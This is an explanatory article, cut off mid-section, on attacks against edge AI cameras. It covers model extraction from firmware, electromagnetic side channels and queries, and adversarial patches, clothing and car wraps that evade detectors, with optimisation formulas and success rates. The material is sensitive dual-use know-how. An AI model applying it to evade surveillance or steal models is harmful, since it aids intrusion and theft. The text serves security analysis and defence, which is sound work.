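# Security risks of running AI models on edge devices for video surveillance and traffic management

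## How AI cameras at the edge work and why they may be easy targets

In video surveillance and traffic management, edge AI means running an image-recognition model in or near the camera instead of sending all the video to a distant data centre. Shops, building owners and road authorities use it to count people and vehicles, read licence plates, raise an alarm when someone enters a closed area, and tell traffic lights that a car or pedestrian is waiting. For decades, security cameras only recorded or transmitted video. *How Edge AI Is Redefining the Camera's Role* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Security Business, ranks the shift to edge AI alongside the industry's earlier move from analogue to networked video.

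Engineers call a device of this kind an edge node. Its defining feature is that it runs the model itself, turning frames into a list of objects, an alarm or a number. A camera that only streams also has a processor and software, but it compresses the video and sends it to another machine for recognition. That machine may be a server on the same site, typically in a locked equipment room, or a cloud service that receives the video over the internet. *A Survey on Securing Image-Centric Edge Intelligence*, by Tang, Hu and colleagues, draws the lines a little differently, between end devices that produce the data, edge servers that support the end devices in an area, and the cloud. It also describes systems that split one task among several machines. Commercial use of the term is loose too, and Intel's *Build Scalable Edge AI Video Surveillance Solutions for Smart Cities* calls a video recorder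 with built-in analytics an edge node. For security, where the model file is and who can physically reach it matter more than the label, so a camera on a pole and a server behind two locked doors differ greatly even if they run the same software.

The most obvious reason to analyze video at the edge is to save bandwidth, since video files are large while a detection consists of only four box coordinates, a label and a score. Texas Instruments (2023) lists reduced load on the cloud link as a main benefit of boxes that add analysis to ordinary cameras. Edge processing also avoids delay, which matters because an alarm or a longer green phase loses its value if it has to wait for a round trip over a busy network. It helps privacy too, because when only descriptions leave the site, less footage crosses networks or accumulates in a central store. Security Business makes the same point about privacy,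 but adds that every such camera is a networked computer with firmware and stored data, and needs the same care as any other computer.

### The hardware

The smallest edge node is a camera with a chip that can run AI models. The Q1728 camera from the Swedish manufacturer Axis uses the ARTPEC-9 processor, which has a separate unit for neural networks. Back to the Office's retail listing, *Axis Q1728-LE Box IP security camera*, gives the power draw of one version. A compute box analyses video from several cameras. One example, Hanwha Vision's *AIB-800A-OP* (2025), belongs indoors because it tolerates only 0 to 40 °C.

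The remaining form, which traffic engineers encounter most, is a computer in a roadside cabinet beside the signal controller (the computer that switches the traffic lights). The Czech supplier DataFromSky sells a large one, the *TrafficXRoads OV008-O-AGX32* (2026), and a smaller one, the *TrafficXRoads I132-O-NX8-128GB* (2025), which works from −40 to 70 °C. Miovision (2024) offers a comparable unit with its own mobile-network modem.

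| Form | Product | Cameras | Memory | AI processor | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip in the camera | Axis Q1728 | 1 | 4 GB | ARTPEC-9 | 7.8 W typical, 25.5 W maximum |
| Compute box | Hanwha Vision AIB-800A-OP | up to 8 | 8 GB | NVIDIA Orin NX | 28 W |
| Roadside cabinet | DataFromSky I132 | up to 6 | 8 GB | NVIDIA Orin NX | 10–40 W for the processor module |
| Roadside cabinet | DataFromSky OV008 | up to 14 | 32 GB | NVIDIA AGX Orin | up to 35 W, plus 75 W to feed cameras |
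| Roadside cabinet | Miovision Core DCM | 2–3 in the power figures | not listed | NVIDIA Volta, 512 cores | 114 W typical, with two cameras |

NVIDIA rates the 8 GB Orin NX at 117 trillion operations a second and the 32 GB AGX Orin at 241 trillion, but multiple cameras share each machine. With all eight video streams connected, Hanwha's box has 1 GB of memory and 3.5 watts per stream. Axis (2025) builds a corner camera on the previous chip, ARTPEC-8, with only 2 GB of memory.

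### From the sensor to the alert

A camera filming a junction at 30 frames a second produces a new frame about every 33 milliseconds. A node that processes one frame at a time must complete all its processing steps within that time to keep up.

The sensor delivers the full picture, up to 3840 × 2160 pixels on the Axis Q1728. If the model runs in a separate box, the camera first compresses the picture and the box decompresses it. The node then shrinks the picture. DataFromSky quotes the speed of its cabinet computers for frames of 640 × 384 pixels, which have about one thirty-fourth as many pixels as the full Axis picture. At that size, a pedestrian who was 60 pixels wide in the original is 10 pixels wide.

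The small frame goes to the detector, a neural network that outputs boxes, each with a class label such as "car" and a confidence score. Axis (2023) publishes timings for several off-the-shelf detectors on its own cameras and updates them with each release of the camera's operating system. On the Q1728, a compact detector called SSD MobileNet v2 takes 10.35 milliseconds and SSDLite MobileDet takes 21.00. YOLOv5n, a small member of a popular family of detectors, takes 42.59, which exceeds the limit even without the other steps. Slower detectors are not always more accurate. SSD MobileNet v2 scores 25.6%, SSDLite MobileDet 32.9% and YOLOv5n 23.3% on mean average precision, which measures how well boxes and labels match those that people drew by hand. The most accurate detector in the list, YOLOv5m, scores 38.1% but takes 53.22 milliseconds. A designer who wants to analyse every frame in sequence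 on that camera would therefore have to use SSDLite MobileDet instead, which scores about five percentage points lower. Axis warns that these are demonstration models, and it did not measure their accuracy on the cameras themselves, so a commercial product may well do better.

Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for one object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes. This also takes time. D-Robotics' *Object Detection* lists 5 to 13 milliseconds per frame for all the processing after the detector on one edge chip.

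A tracker then links the surviving boxes to those of earlier frames, so that each car keeps the same identity as it crosses the picture. The node applies rules to these tracks. An operator draws a line or a zone on the camera view and attaches a condition to it, such as a vehicle crossing against the permitted direction or a person staying for more than a minute. DataFromSky's software lets an engineer imitate an inductive loop, the coil of wire under the road that senses vehicles, anywhere in the view, and the computer can evaluate more than a hundred such tasks in parallel. When a condition holds, the node sends an alert to a guard, adds one to a count, or passes a message to the signal controller.

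Few steps after the detector in this chain use the image again. A licence-plate reader does, but the rules use only boxes and tracks. Trackers can bridge a gap of a few frames, but if the detector misses a cyclist for long enough, the cyclist is absent from every later step.

The 33-millisecond limit is less strict in practice than this account suggests, because a node can process several frames at once or skip some, but it still applies. DataFromSky's larger computer handles 600 frames a second with basic detection, or about 43 for each of its 14 cameras. With licence-plate reading switched on, the total falls to 250, or about 18 per camera. The smaller computer falls from 218 to 92, or about 15 for each of its six cameras. At full load with plate reading, both can therefore analyse only about 50 to 60% of the frames from a camera that records 30 a second.

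### Firmware, application and model

The software on an edge node has three layers, which change on different schedules. The firmware, at the bottom, is the operating system and low-level software stored on the device. Axis issues it as numbered downloads, with recent versions for the Q1728 including 12.5.73 and 12.6.85. The application runs on top of the firmware and holds the rules, the user interface and the connections to other systems. The model is a file of learned numbers that the application loads. *DetectX* (pandosme, 2025) explains how to train a YOLOv5 detector on one's own labelled pictures and build it into an application for Axis cameras. With this method, a better model requires a new build of the application, but the firmware can stay the same.

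Each layer has different weaknesses, which need separate fixes. For example, a firmware update can fix a flaw in the network software without making the detector harder to fool, and retraining the detector does not fix a weak password.

Different chips may also need separate model updates. Axis lists five families of AI chip in its devices, with differing file formats and conversion steps. Most use models whose numbers are stored as 8-bit integers (quantization). Axis' *Recommended model architecture* recommends ResNet-18 as the basic network for ARTPEC-8 and MobileNet v2 for ARTPEC-9. A supplier who discovers a weakness in a detector may therefore have to retrain, convert and test it several times. DataFromSky offers remote updates for its cabinet computers if they have an internet connection. If they don't, a technician presumably has to drive to the junction.

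### Attacks through the picture

An intruder can attack an edge node like any other computer, through a weak password or a software flaw, but can also attack the model through the images it analyzes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) defines an adversarial example as an input altered, within stated constraints, to deceive a model in use. It traces the idea to work on spam filters in the mid-2000s. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to the idea by showing that tiny changes to images could mislead strong neural networks.

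The usual formal statement takes an image x, its correct answer y, and a model f. A loss function L gives a number that is large when the model's output is wrong. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. If size means the largest change to any pixel, on the common scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets the attacker make each pixel up to 8 steps lighter or darker, which people hardly notice. For a detector, y is the full set of correct boxes and labels, and the loss grows when a box is missing, misplaced or mislabelled. An attacker who wants a particular false answer replaces y with that answer and minimises the loss instead. Outdoors, the limit is different because a passer-by cannot edit the camera's pixels directly. A printed pattern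 can change pixels as much as ink allows, but only within the area it covers, and it must keep working as distance, angle and light vary.

How an attacker solves the problem depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The simplest method takes one step in that direction. Stronger methods take many small steps, bringing the result back within the budget after each one. The US standards institute NIST (2025) reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge, including the training data, and would call someone with only the model file a gray-box attacker, while Tekeste and colleagues require only full access to the parameters. The broader definition suits cameras better because the parameters are enough to calculate the gradient.

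A black-box attacker lacks the model's parameters, so they submit altered images and observe how the labels or scores change. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker can avoid querying the target by training or downloading a substitute model, making a white-box adversarial example against it, and using the result on the target. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

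The query method is hard to use on street cameras. A customer of a cloud service gets an answer to every image, but someone standing in front of a camera does not learn which boxes the detector drew or how confident it was. A traffic light that turns green for a detected car does reveal a little about the detector's output. Otherwise, an outsider has to rely on transfer or obtain the model or a device that runs it. An attacker who has a camera of the same type may be able to run as many queries as they want, and perhaps read out the model's parameters too.

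Attacks can be classified by purpose, separately from the attacker's access. An attack on integrity makes the output wrong, as when a person disappears from the detector's list or a car appears on an empty road. An attack on availability prevents people from getting results in time. For a traffic camera, a detection that arrives after the car has left the junction is little better than none. An attack on confidentiality extracts something secret, such as the model or the footage, and NIST classifies it under "privacy". NIST leaves conventional break-ins to other taxonomies, which is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. For an edge node, the two must be considered together, because a break-in may be the shortest route to the model and an intruder with full control can pursue all these aims at once.

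### The argument in three premises

The case for regarding edge nodes as easy targets runs as follows.

1. Attackers can get hold of the device and, through it, the model.
2. Limited computing power weakens the model and rules out costly defences.
3. Slow updates keep every weakness open for longer.

Therefore edge nodes are attractive targets, and more attractive than the same model would be in a data centre.

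Each premise has some initial support but could fail. On the first, Tang and colleagues write that attacks on central AI services are typically black-box, while attacks at the edge may be gray-box or even white-box. However, they are discussing data theft in systems where many participants compute and train together, so their remark does not establish that a thief can extract the model from a stolen camera. On the second, NIST says the most promising defences against adversarial examples reduce accuracy or demand heavy computation. A node that already skips frames has little accuracy or computing power to spare, but some of the extra computation happens during training, in a data centre, and need not burden the camera. The third premise depends more on suppliers and owners than on technology, so it may hold for one product but not another.

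The conclusion that edge cameras are easier targets than data centres needs its own support, because some attacks work wherever the model runs. A printed pattern meant to fool the detector enters through the camera's lens whether the detector runs in the camera or in a distant data centre. A break-in at a data centre could also expose thousands of video feeds, while a break-in at one camera exposes one street. The argument therefore depends heavily on how similar the cameras are. If thousands of them carry the same firmware and the same model, an attacker who buys one and studies it at home learns something about all of them.

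## How attackers obtain the model from a device

An attacker who has bought or stolen a camera can read the model file from the device's storage or from a firmware download. They can also infer the network's structure and parameters from the electromagnetic signals that the chip emits while it runs, or feed the device pictures and train an imitation on its outputs. Researchers call all of these methods model extraction, but the results differ in value. The original file, if the attacker can decode it, contains the exact parameters that a white-box attack needs, while an imitation only produces the same outputs most of the time.

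### Reading the model from storage

Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI'll Be Watching You* how their team at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, took apart three versions of the Wyze Cam, an inexpensive home camera. They found the person-detection model inside a software library, stored as one large block of data. The format was specific to Ingenic, which makes the camera's chip, but the team worked out enough of it to list the network's layers and to see that the model takes colour images of 448 × 256 pixels. Wyze's cameras download these files from the company. Once the team understood this process, they downloaded the files for two camera types themselves and no longer needed the hardware to get the model.

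Running the model on pictures of the team's choice was harder because it required full control of a camera. On the V3 Pro, the team gained control through a flaw that Wyze had fixed in January 2024 but that still worked because they had not updated their camera. The V4, released that March, had the same flaw, which Wyze fixed after the team reported it. The V3 Pro's model could not run on an ordinary computer because the software depends on the camera's neural-network chip, so the team passed pictures to the detection program on the camera and read the confidence scores from its logs.

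The researchers used this set-up to test what the camera reacts to. It did not count a face alone as a person, and it alerted its owner to a person only if the confidence score was above 0.5. The researchers could suppress all detections or make a person register as a package by editing the settings files. Such tampering affects only that one camera, and an intruder with this much control could also switch it off, though the owner might notice that sooner.

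The team also looked for pictures that would lower the person score when someone held them up. In one photograph, a person stood behind a printed picture of a car, and the model reported a vehicle with a confidence of 0.87 and no person. When the team digitally blanked out the car, the model detected the person with a confidence of 0.82, so the picture hiding part of the body can't fully explain the missed detection. A picture of a dog lowered the person score from 0.81 to 0.45, just under the alert threshold. The effect varied with small changes in distance and angle, and the team considered the pictures too unreliable for a real attack.

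Although the team had the model file, they found these pictures by trial and error, without calculating gradients. For a white-box attack, an attacker must first convert the file into a form that ordinary machine-learning software can use. Some evidence suggests this is feasible for other formats. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes REDLC, a tool that recovers models from the machine code produced by a neural-network compiler called TVM. REDLC recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy, and attacks built on the recovered models cut the targets' accuracy by an average of 88.65%. Compilation alone therefore gives little protection, at least for well-known networks.

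The review also cites an analysis that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Phone apps are an easy case because anyone can download the whole package, and the figure doesn't measure how many cameras are equally exposed. Suppliers can make extraction harder by not publishing firmware and by encrypting the device's storage. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that hackers pulled down a Flock licence-plate camera, copied its storage and recovered an encryption key, but that much of the most sensitive data stayed encrypted.

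### What electromagnetic emissions reveal

Even if the stored file is encrypted, the chip has to compute with the decrypted parameters when the model runs. Each operation switches transistors, which changes the current and therefore the magnetic field around the device. A recording of these changes during one run is called a trace, and an attack that uses such physical by-products is called a side-channel attack.

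The network's structure is easier to recover than its parameters. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of the power cable of a desktop graphics processor (GPU). A GPU finishes one step of a network before it starts the next, so the magnetic signal drops sharply between steps. The researchers trained a classifier to identify each step's type, estimated the size of each layer, then adjusted these estimates so that every layer's output fitted the next layer's input. They reconstructed networks as deep as ResNet101, which has about a hundred layers. The signal depended on the kind of operation and hardly at all on the numbers involved, so it did not reveal the parameters. They also needed large batches, such as 64 to 96 images, to get a clear signal, whereas a roadside computer typically handles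 a few frames at a time.

In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) tested an attack on the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for edge AI, using single images. They recorded 15,900 traces from 120 models, which covered 15 well-known network designs with random parameters. Their classifier identified the correct design for 99% of the 900 test traces, and an attacker needs only one trace of the target. But they assumed that the target used one of the 15 designs, and the attack would fail on any other design unless the attacker first recorded examples of it. They also trained and tested on the same physical device and ran its GPU at 76 MHz, far below its maximum of 920 MHz.

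Recovering the parameters is much more laborious. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used the fact that a chip can't add up all the products in a layer at once. It keeps a running sum:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j · x_j

Here x_j is an input value, w_j is the weight (a learned number) that multiplies it, and s_(j−1) is the sum so far. The attacker knows the inputs and has already worked out the earlier weights, so only w_j is unknown. For each possible value of w_j, the attacker calculates how many bits of the stored sum would flip and compares that prediction with the strength of the signal.

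For example, suppose the sum so far is 4, or 0100 in binary. If the input is 1, a weight of 1 gives 5 (0101), which flips one bit, and a weight of 3 gives 7 (0111), which flips two. If the input is 2, a weight of 1 gives 6 (0110), which still flips one bit, but a weight of 3 gives 10 (1010), which flips three. A stronger signal for the second input therefore suggests a weight of 3. Noise hides this difference in any single trace, so the attacker needs a huge number of traces. The attacker must also distinguish among about 35,000 candidates for each 16-bit weight, if considering only values between −5 and 5.

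The researchers' target was EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, with its parameters set at random. They removed the heatsink from each board, cooled the board with an external fan, and held a probe near the capacitors beside the chip. Their oscilloscope took 10 billion samples a second. The attacker also needs a second, identical device to practise on and to find when each weight affects the signal.

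| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers reached | first two | first |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align traces | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million parameters, so even the larger result covers only 0.2% of the network. At six minutes per weight, one machine would need about 60 years to extract them all. The work is easy to divide among many machines, and Horvath and colleagues judge full extraction beyond their own means but possible for a well-funded company or state. The 8-bit numbers that most camera chips use add another obstacle. From the second layer on, the Orin Nano multiplies four 8-bit weights in one instruction,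 so the attacker has to guess all four together from about 4.3 billion combinations. Carefully chosen inputs might avoid this, but the researchers had not shown that they work in deeper layers. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which is difficult for a device on a street corner.

*BarraCUDA* predicted that deeper layers would not need more traces. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *BarraCUDA*, found the opposite. It simulated the attack with noise-free measurements to test whether better equipment could make it work. Even then, 150,000 traces did not recover every weight of a small eight-layer image classifier exactly, whereas fewer than ten are needed to recover the key of AES, a standard cipher.

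One reason is rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, the numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart, so adding either 0.001 or 0.002 to a running sum of 10 still gives 10. Two slightly different weights can therefore produce identical traces, however good the probe. The other reason is that a trained network gradually reduces varied pictures to a few categories, so the values deep inside it vary less and the attacker has less to compare.

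An attacker may be content with an approximate copy, which takes much less effort to obtain. With 5,000 noise-free traces, Qaiss and colleagues obtained a copy of the eight-layer network that was as accurate as the original, because later steps in a network cancel out many small errors. But the number of traces needed rose roughly exponentially with depth. VGG-11, with 11 layers, took 20,000 traces. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by their count, 200,000 were not enough, and the computation alone cost more than $5,000. ResNet-18 is the basic network that Axis recommends for its ARTPEC-8 cameras.

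Realistic noise makes the attack much less effective. In a simulation with noise matched to the *BarraCUDA* measurements and up to 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of a trained EfficientNet-B0 and 1.74% in the second. Under the original study's easier conditions, with random weights and the correct earlier values filled in at every step, it had recovered 85.76% and 76.39%. The earlier success therefore seems to have depended a good deal on the test conditions.

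This result may not hold for cameras, because Qaiss and colleagues studied only 16-bit floating-point networks and say that integer arithmetic may be easier to attack. *Kraken* (2026), a related study of electromagnetic attacks, notes that an attacker may not need the whole network. In the noise-free simulations, keeping the recovered early layers and retraining the rest reduced the training data needed for an equivalent model. *Kraken* also reports a first demonstration that signals from a desktop GPU running a language model can be detected at a distance, but this is far short of recovering a detection model's weights from the street. For now, an attacker who can keep a camera in a laboratory for ten days with its heatsink removed would probably do better to look for the model file first.

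### Imitating the model through queries

Imitation requires neither the file nor a probe. The attacker collects pictures, records the device's answer to each, and trains a model of their own on the pairs. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of test pictures on which the imitation g and the target f agree:

fidelity = (number of pictures x with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of pictures tested)

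Unlike accuracy, fidelity is higher when an imitation repeats the target's mistakes. This makes it a useful measure for an attacker, who wants to know where the target goes wrong.

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, tried to obtain two 8-bit image classifiers from three microcontroller boards, which are much smaller than the computers in traffic cabinets. One classifier sorted small pictures into ten categories, and the other decided whether a person was present. A second microcontroller replaced the image sensor, fed in digital pictures, and read the predicted label from the board's output. The researchers assumed that the attacker sees only this label, without a confidence score, and does not know the network's design.

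Each imitation required 50,000 queries, which took between 0.5 and 3.4 hours depending on the board and task. The sensor captures at most 30 frames a second, so 50,000 pictures take at least 28 minutes, and the fastest board was close to that minimum. Fidelity (agreement with the original model) was 82.7–83.8% on the ten-category task and 79.4–82.1% on person detection. The second result is less impressive because random guessing on a yes-or-no question would agree half the time. The imitations of the person classifier were also much less accurate than the original, at 69.6–72.0% against 85.6%, but they still helped the researchers make adversarial examples that misled it.

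Building an imitation of the model takes 50,000 queries once, while attacking the target directly takes up to 1,000 queries for each altered image, according to NIST. At that upper figure, the imitation requires fewer queries in total if the attacker needs more than 50 images. The attacker can also do the remaining work without the device.

The experiment made the attack easier in two ways. It used 50,000 pictures from the targets' own training data, for which a real attacker would have to find a substitute. It also assumed temporary physical access to the device, which the attacker needs to feed in pictures directly, bypassing the lens. Someone who owns the camera could presumably show it pictures on a screen instead and wait for alerts, but this would be slower and less exact. At one picture every five seconds, showing all 50,000 would take almost three days.

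Traffic and surveillance cameras also use object detectors instead of classifiers. *MEAOD* (2023) reports successfully extracting detectors through queries. The attack was only slightly less effective when the attacker's network had a different design from the target's. Huckelberry and colleagues found something similar with classifiers. On their ten-category task, an imitation from a different family of networks did slightly better than one from the same family. In *MEAOD*, the quality of the query pictures mattered most. Suitable pictures for a traffic camera are not hard to get, because anyone can film a road. The detector's bounding boxes are harder to get, because a finished product may show its user only a count or an alarm. An attacker who has broken into the device can read the boxes directly, as the HiddenLayer team did, but may by then be able to copy the model as well.

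### One captured device and the rest of the fleet

A manufacturer can give every camera its own password and encryption key at little cost, but the supplier normally trains the model once and copies the same file to every device of that type. Cameras with the same parameters also have the same gradients, so an adversarial example that works on one camera works on another if both receive the same image.

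Extracting a model is more worthwhile when many cameras run it, because the attacker only has to extract it once. The longest extraction in *Breaking TinyML* took 3.4 hours. Spread over 1,000 identical cameras, that is about 12 seconds per camera, plus the time needed to use the extracted model against each one. Ten days of electromagnetic measurements make little sense for a single shop entrance but might be worthwhile for all the junctions in a city. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that an attacker could extract a model once and then reuse a sticker on a licence plate or a pattern on clothing against every device that runs it. However, they tested only digital adversarial images, not physical objects.

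Real fleets are less uniform than this calculation assumes. Cameras are mounted at different heights and run different firmware versions, and operators may have changed the thresholds. Even within one brand, the Wyze V3 and V3 Pro used different software libraries and model formats. Suppliers don't seem to have introduced this variety for security, but it gives some protection. That protection is limited because adversarial examples often transfer between similar models.

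An attacker who compromises one camera can't control others just because they run the same AI model. The cameras would also have to share a software flaw or a secret. Tracey and colleagues found a shared secret in Wyze cameras, a built-in key for encrypting logs that was the same on all the cameras they checked.

### Attacks that start from a public detector

Attackers may often not need to extract the model from the device. Many detectors are free to download, and developers have good reasons to adapt one, since Horváth and colleagues note that a custom design is expensive and slow to develop. DetectX, for example, starts from YOLOv5. If a product began as a public detector, an attacker can use that detector as the substitute in a transfer attack without touching the camera.

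There seems to be no published count of how many commercial cameras contain adapted public detectors, so it is hard to say how often attackers can use this shortcut. Knowing the design also doesn't give an attacker the parameters, because training on new pictures changes them. Experiments by Qaiss and colleagues suggest that having the real parameters helps. They compared models that kept different numbers of layers from the target, with the rest retrained, and attacked the target with adversarial examples made on each. The attacks succeeded more often when the model had kept more of the target's layers.

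But that result also partly supports the objection. Developers who adapt a public detector often leave its early layers unchanged or nearly unchanged, so an attacker with the public version may already have what a partial extraction would provide. Attackers probably gain the most from extraction when suppliers train their own networks from scratch, and those suppliers also have the most reason to protect them.

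The objection weakens the case against edge devices in particular, because this shortcut works just as well on an adapted detector in a data centre. An attacker who has captured a camera can still use it to test pictures, checking which label and score each one produces and at what distance the effect disappears.

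## Misleading cameras with printed patterns and light

An attacker can change a detector's output without touching the camera by altering the scene in front of the lens. Researchers have tried this with printed boards, clothing, car wraps, frames around licence plates and flashing lamps.

A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, such as an intruder in a closed yard. A false-object attack makes it report a nonexistent one, such as a car on an empty road. In a misclassification attack, the system still detects the object but labels it incorrectly or misreads its text, so that a person is labeled as a dog or a license plate is read as a different number. If a camera raises the alarm only for people, labeling an intruder as a dog prevents the alarm just as hiding the intruder would, although a guard who reviews the list of detections could still find the entry.

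An optimised pattern lowers a detector's score while leaving most of the object visible, whereas a balaclava or a piece of cardboard over a licence plate defeats recognition by hiding the information. But a pattern that a person holds up also covers part of their body, so researchers have to compare it with a plain object of the same size to measure the pattern's own effect. The HiddenLayer team did something similar in its Wyze test when it blanked out the picture of a car.

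### How researchers optimise a patch

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) say in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* that they were the first to optimise an adversarial patch that hides people. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas people differ in build, clothes and posture. The researchers targeted YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector. For each of many possible boxes, it calculates an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a separate score for each class.

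The researchers first ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians to find the people. They pasted the current version of the patch onto the middle of each person and ran the detector again. They then calculated how each pixel of the patch should change to lower the highest remaining score, adjusted the pixels a little, and repeated the process. They kept the detector's parameters fixed.

Since the detector marks the people, nobody has to label the pictures by hand. Thys and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore use footage of the place they want to enter. This should suit surveillance cameras particularly well, because a fixed camera keeps the same background and viewing angle.

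Formally, the optimiser looks for the patch P that solves this problem:

minimise L(P) = L_obj(P) + α · L_nps(P) + β · L_tv(P)

The first term is the detection score, averaged over many photographs x and random changes t:

L_obj(P) = average over x and t of [ max_i s_i(x, t(P)) ]

Here t(P) is the patch after a random change, and s_i is the objectness score of the i-th possible box in the photograph with the patch pasted in. Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees each way, resized it, changed its brightness and contrast, and added noise. Researchers call averaging over such changes "expectation over transformation". It favours patterns that work fairly well in many conditions over patterns that work perfectly in one. For example, a patch that lowers the score to 0.1 when upright but leaves it at 0.9 when tilted averages 0.5, so a patch that scores 0.3 in both positions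 would do better by this measure.

The other two terms deal with printing. Printers can't reproduce every colour, so L_nps adds up the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest printable one. L_tv adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, a sum that is low for smooth patterns and high for fine speckle that would blur in print or at a distance. The researchers chose the weights α and β by trial and error.

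In a digital test with the patch, the detector found only 26.46% of the people it had found in the unaltered photographs. With a patch of random noise, it still found 87.14%. Covering part of the body thus explains about 13 percentage points of the drop, and the pattern explains the other 61. Lowering only the score for the class "person" was much less effective, leaving 77.58% detected. When the researchers lowered the objectness and class scores together, one patch ended up looking like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

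The team also printed a patch about 40 centimetres square and filmed people holding it. It generally seemed to work, but they did not measure how often. The holder had to keep it in the middle of the body, where the team had always placed it during optimisation. The patches also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

### Patches made from scores alone

Thys and colleagues needed the model's parameters to calculate gradients. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, an attack that needs only the detector's boxes, labels and confidence scores. It picks a spot in the picture, tries several random variations of the patch there, and measures how much each one lowers the confidence score. It then shifts the patch's pixels towards the better variations and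 uses the results to choose the next spot. The patch starts small and grows only when progress stalls.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the score of the picture's highest-scoring class fell by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or lower. PatchBandit achieved this on 77.5% of pictures with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, which uses the newer transformer architecture. The median patch covered 0.9% of the picture for Faster R-CNN but 8.3% for the other two. In a frame of 640 × 384 pixels, 8.3% is a square about 143 pixels wide, while a distant pedestrian may be only 10 pixels wide. Smaller objects may need smaller patches, but the result can't be assumed to apply to a camera high on a pole.

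The paper gives two different medians for the number of queries the attack needs. For YOLOv5 they are 1,079 and 49, and for Faster R-CNN they are 177 and 8. The higher figure is about 22 times the lower one in both cases, so the lower ones probably count rounds of about 22 queries each. If so, the attack on YOLOv5 takes a median of 1,079 queries, close to the 1,000 that NIST gives as a typical upper limit. An attacker could make that many queries on their own camera if they can read its scores.

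PatchBandit also makes a separate patch for each picture, but someone walking past a camera needs one patch that works in every frame. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tried a printed patch on bottles under four conditions, at distances of 40 to 54 centimetres. YOLOv5 had recognised the bare bottles with a confidence above 0.90. With the patch, it detected a chair in one case and a TV monitor in another. In the other two, which involved new bottles, it drew the box in the wrong place but still detected a bottle, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81. At least two of the four attempts would therefore have failed the researchers' own digital test.

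### Clothing and car wraps

Project noRecognition, led by security specialist Bill Swearingen, has searched for patterns on a much larger scale. Fast Company Middle East reports that the project ran 31.7 million digital tests in an attempt to confuse 11 computer-vision models. According to Bitdefender, it uses reinforcement learning, so the pattern generator learns from the results of its earlier attempts.

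The most detailed figures come second-hand, from hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an amateur-radio blog post about the project's research. In simulation, full-coverage clothing prevented detection in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%) against a person detector that the project had extracted from a commercial camera's firmware. Against the public YOLOv5, the rate was 90%. If the two tests are comparable, an attacker who tested patterns only on the public model would overestimate how well they work against the camera's detector.

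The project's test design is better than that of many earlier studies. It compares each pattern with a solid black garment that covers the same area, and counts only the difference as the pattern's effect. If the black garment prevented detection in 10% of cases and the pattern in 65%, the pattern would score 55 percentage points. The project also tests the patterns on people whose images were not used in the optimisation. However, hamradio.my gives no black-garment result for the 61.7% figure, so readers cannot tell how much of it is due to the pattern.

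There is much less evidence from real streets. At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, Swearingen and the car-video producer Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. TechSpot quotes him, "We proved it was effective," but the published accounts give no success rate. One missed car would prove little, since even a camera that detects 95% of cars misses one in 20. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that Roseville, California, found its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Separating the pattern's effect from such errors would require repeated drives in the same car with and without the wrap.

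In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) describes the results as promising but reports "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use". The project is withholding its strongest patterns so that camera operators can't train their models on them. This also prevents outsiders from checking the patterns.

Other clothing has the same problem. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) reports on a demonstration of a shirt that Simon Weckert designed in response to police cameras at a Berlin subway stop. A demonstration can show that a shirt works in one setting, but not how often it fails, which a buyer needs to know. *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) warns that such products may be mostly security theatre and argues that there is no reason to trust them without serious testing.

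A pattern that fools the detector does not stop the camera from recording, so a person watching the video would still see a brightly patterned car. But if an edge node sends only its detections and deletes the video, investigators may have no footage of a car the detector missed.

### Frames around licence plates

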